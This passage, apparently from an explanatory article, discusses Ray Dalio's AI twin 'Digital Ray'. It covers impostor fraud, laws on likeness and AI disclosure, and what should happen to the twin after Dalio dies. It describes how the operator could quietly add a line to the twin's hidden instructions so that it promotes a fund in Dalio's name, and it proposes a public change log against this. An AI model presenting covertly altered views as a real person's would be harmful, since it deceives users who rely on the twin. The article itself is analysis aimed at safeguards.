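The counterargument is that fakes will appear anyway, so people are better off with an official version they control. The founders of 2wai, an app that promises to clone anyone in under three minutes, made it in Axios' *Hollywood duo wants you to own your AI self* (2025). An official twin gives impostors little that they can't already get from Dalio's many interviews. It could also give his followers somewhere to ask, "Is Ray running a stock group on WhatsApp?" But a short, dated list of official addresses would answer that more reliably than a language model, though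 only for people suspicious enough to look.

On balance, Digital Ray probably makes a fake Dalio slightly easier to believe, although no one appears to have tested this. Dalio could avoid most of the damage by adding the twin's exact address to the fraud warning and promising that the twin will never contact anyone first, ask for money or move a conversation to another app. People would then have a rule almost as simple as the old one.

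### What the law requires

Fraud is illegal with or without AI, but whether someone may copy a person's voice or face at all is a newer question. Scarlett Johansson raised it in 2024, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice that resembled hers after she had declined to provide one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that the company had hired another actor and never meant the voice to sound like Johansson's, but OpenAI stopped using it.

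Much of US law on AI copies of people varies by state. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect on 1 July 2024, gives people a property right in their voice as well as their name, photograph and likeness. It covers simulated voices if listeners can readily identify the person. People can sue anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorized copy, or who distributes a tool whose main purpose is to make such copies. The provision on tools probably wouldn't cover a general voice-cloning service with many legitimate customers.

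Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that supply AI systems for direct conversation to design them so that users learn they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The duty applies to foreign companies that offer a system in the EU. The name "Digital Ray" makes it fairly obvious that users are talking to a machine, so Digital Ray's operator should have little trouble complying. Under a separate duty covering deepfakes, an organization that played a lifelike speech by Reid AI to an audience in Berlin would have to disclose that AI had generated it.

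None of this would have stopped "Emme Osborne". Laws on likeness and disclosure work against companies that are easy to find and have a reputation to protect, but the people behind a WhatsApp group first have to be found. Platforms are easier to reach, and they would probably prevent more losses by checking advertisements that show Ray Dalio's face before running them than victims would by suing the advertisers afterward.

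### What happens to a twin when the person dies?

Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, died in 2023, and an AI copy of him addressed the company's annual meeting the next year. SenseTime's engineers had made the copy from video and audio clips, according to The Week's *Why deepfakes of dead loved ones are big business in China*. The copy said the previous year had been "tough for everyone". In 2025, Robin Williams's daughter Zelda asked fans to stop sending her AI videos of her late father, and wrote that it was "NOT what he'd want".

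Fortune noted that Dalio's death would leave Digital Ray with no new statements from him to draw on.

They could freeze the twin so that it draws only on what Dalio wrote and said in his lifetime, and either declines questions about later events or answers them with a date attached. In 2045, it would still give his advice on handling a dishonest business partner, but if someone asked about that week's bond market, it would give his general principles and a reminder that he never saw that market.

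Freezing the twin is hard because its answers depend on the language model as well as the documents. If another company supplies the model, that company will eventually retire it, and the replacement may give different answers from the same books. A model trained in 2040 would also contain information about events up to then, which could appear in replies that are supposed to be Dalio's. To avoid these problems, the operator would need a copy of the model that it could run indefinitely, though the software would look more dated every year.

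The alternative is to let the twin keep producing new opinions, with the operator supplying news and the model predicting what Dalio might have thought. This would be more useful at first. But nobody could tell the operator when the twin was wrong about him, and if its replies went back into the store of documents, later answers would build on earlier guesses. After 20 years, users might be relying on reasoning that began with Dalio's ideas but that he had never seen.

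While Dalio is alive, researchers could estimate how quickly this goes wrong. They could build a version from material dated before 2020, give it the news up to 2026, and compare its views on debt, gold and AI with what he has said since 2020. If its views had drifted far from his in those six years, there would be a strong case for freezing the twin.

Whoever runs the twin could also change its views on purpose. Kwek reports in *Some of tech's CEO suite is cloning itself with AI* that Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, thinks the main risk of AI clones is that identity becomes programmable. After Dalio's death, one line added to Digital Ray's hidden instructions might be enough to make it promote a particular fund in his name. A public record of every change to the instructions would make this much harder to do unnoticed.

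Several parties could claim the right to decide what happens to the twin after Dalio dies. His heirs might control his voice and likeness, his companies own or license the software, and the supplier of the language model can withdraw it. The law may encourage heirs to keep a twin running. In Tennessee, they hold the rights to a person's likeness for ten years after death, and can keep them longer only if they keep using the likeness commercially. Clear written instructions from Dalio would settle most of this. He could name the people in charge, list subjects on which the twin must stop giving opinions, and set a date for shutting it down.

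Dalio, who is 77, doesn't appear to have published such a plan. His remark that the twin makes his thinking available beyond his "own time limitations" seems to be about his schedule. Krasnova reported that he expects the twin to surpass him, which suggests he would rather let it develop than freeze it, but he was describing its progress, not leaving instructions. He could also stop making new statements well before his death, since he plans to "go quiet".
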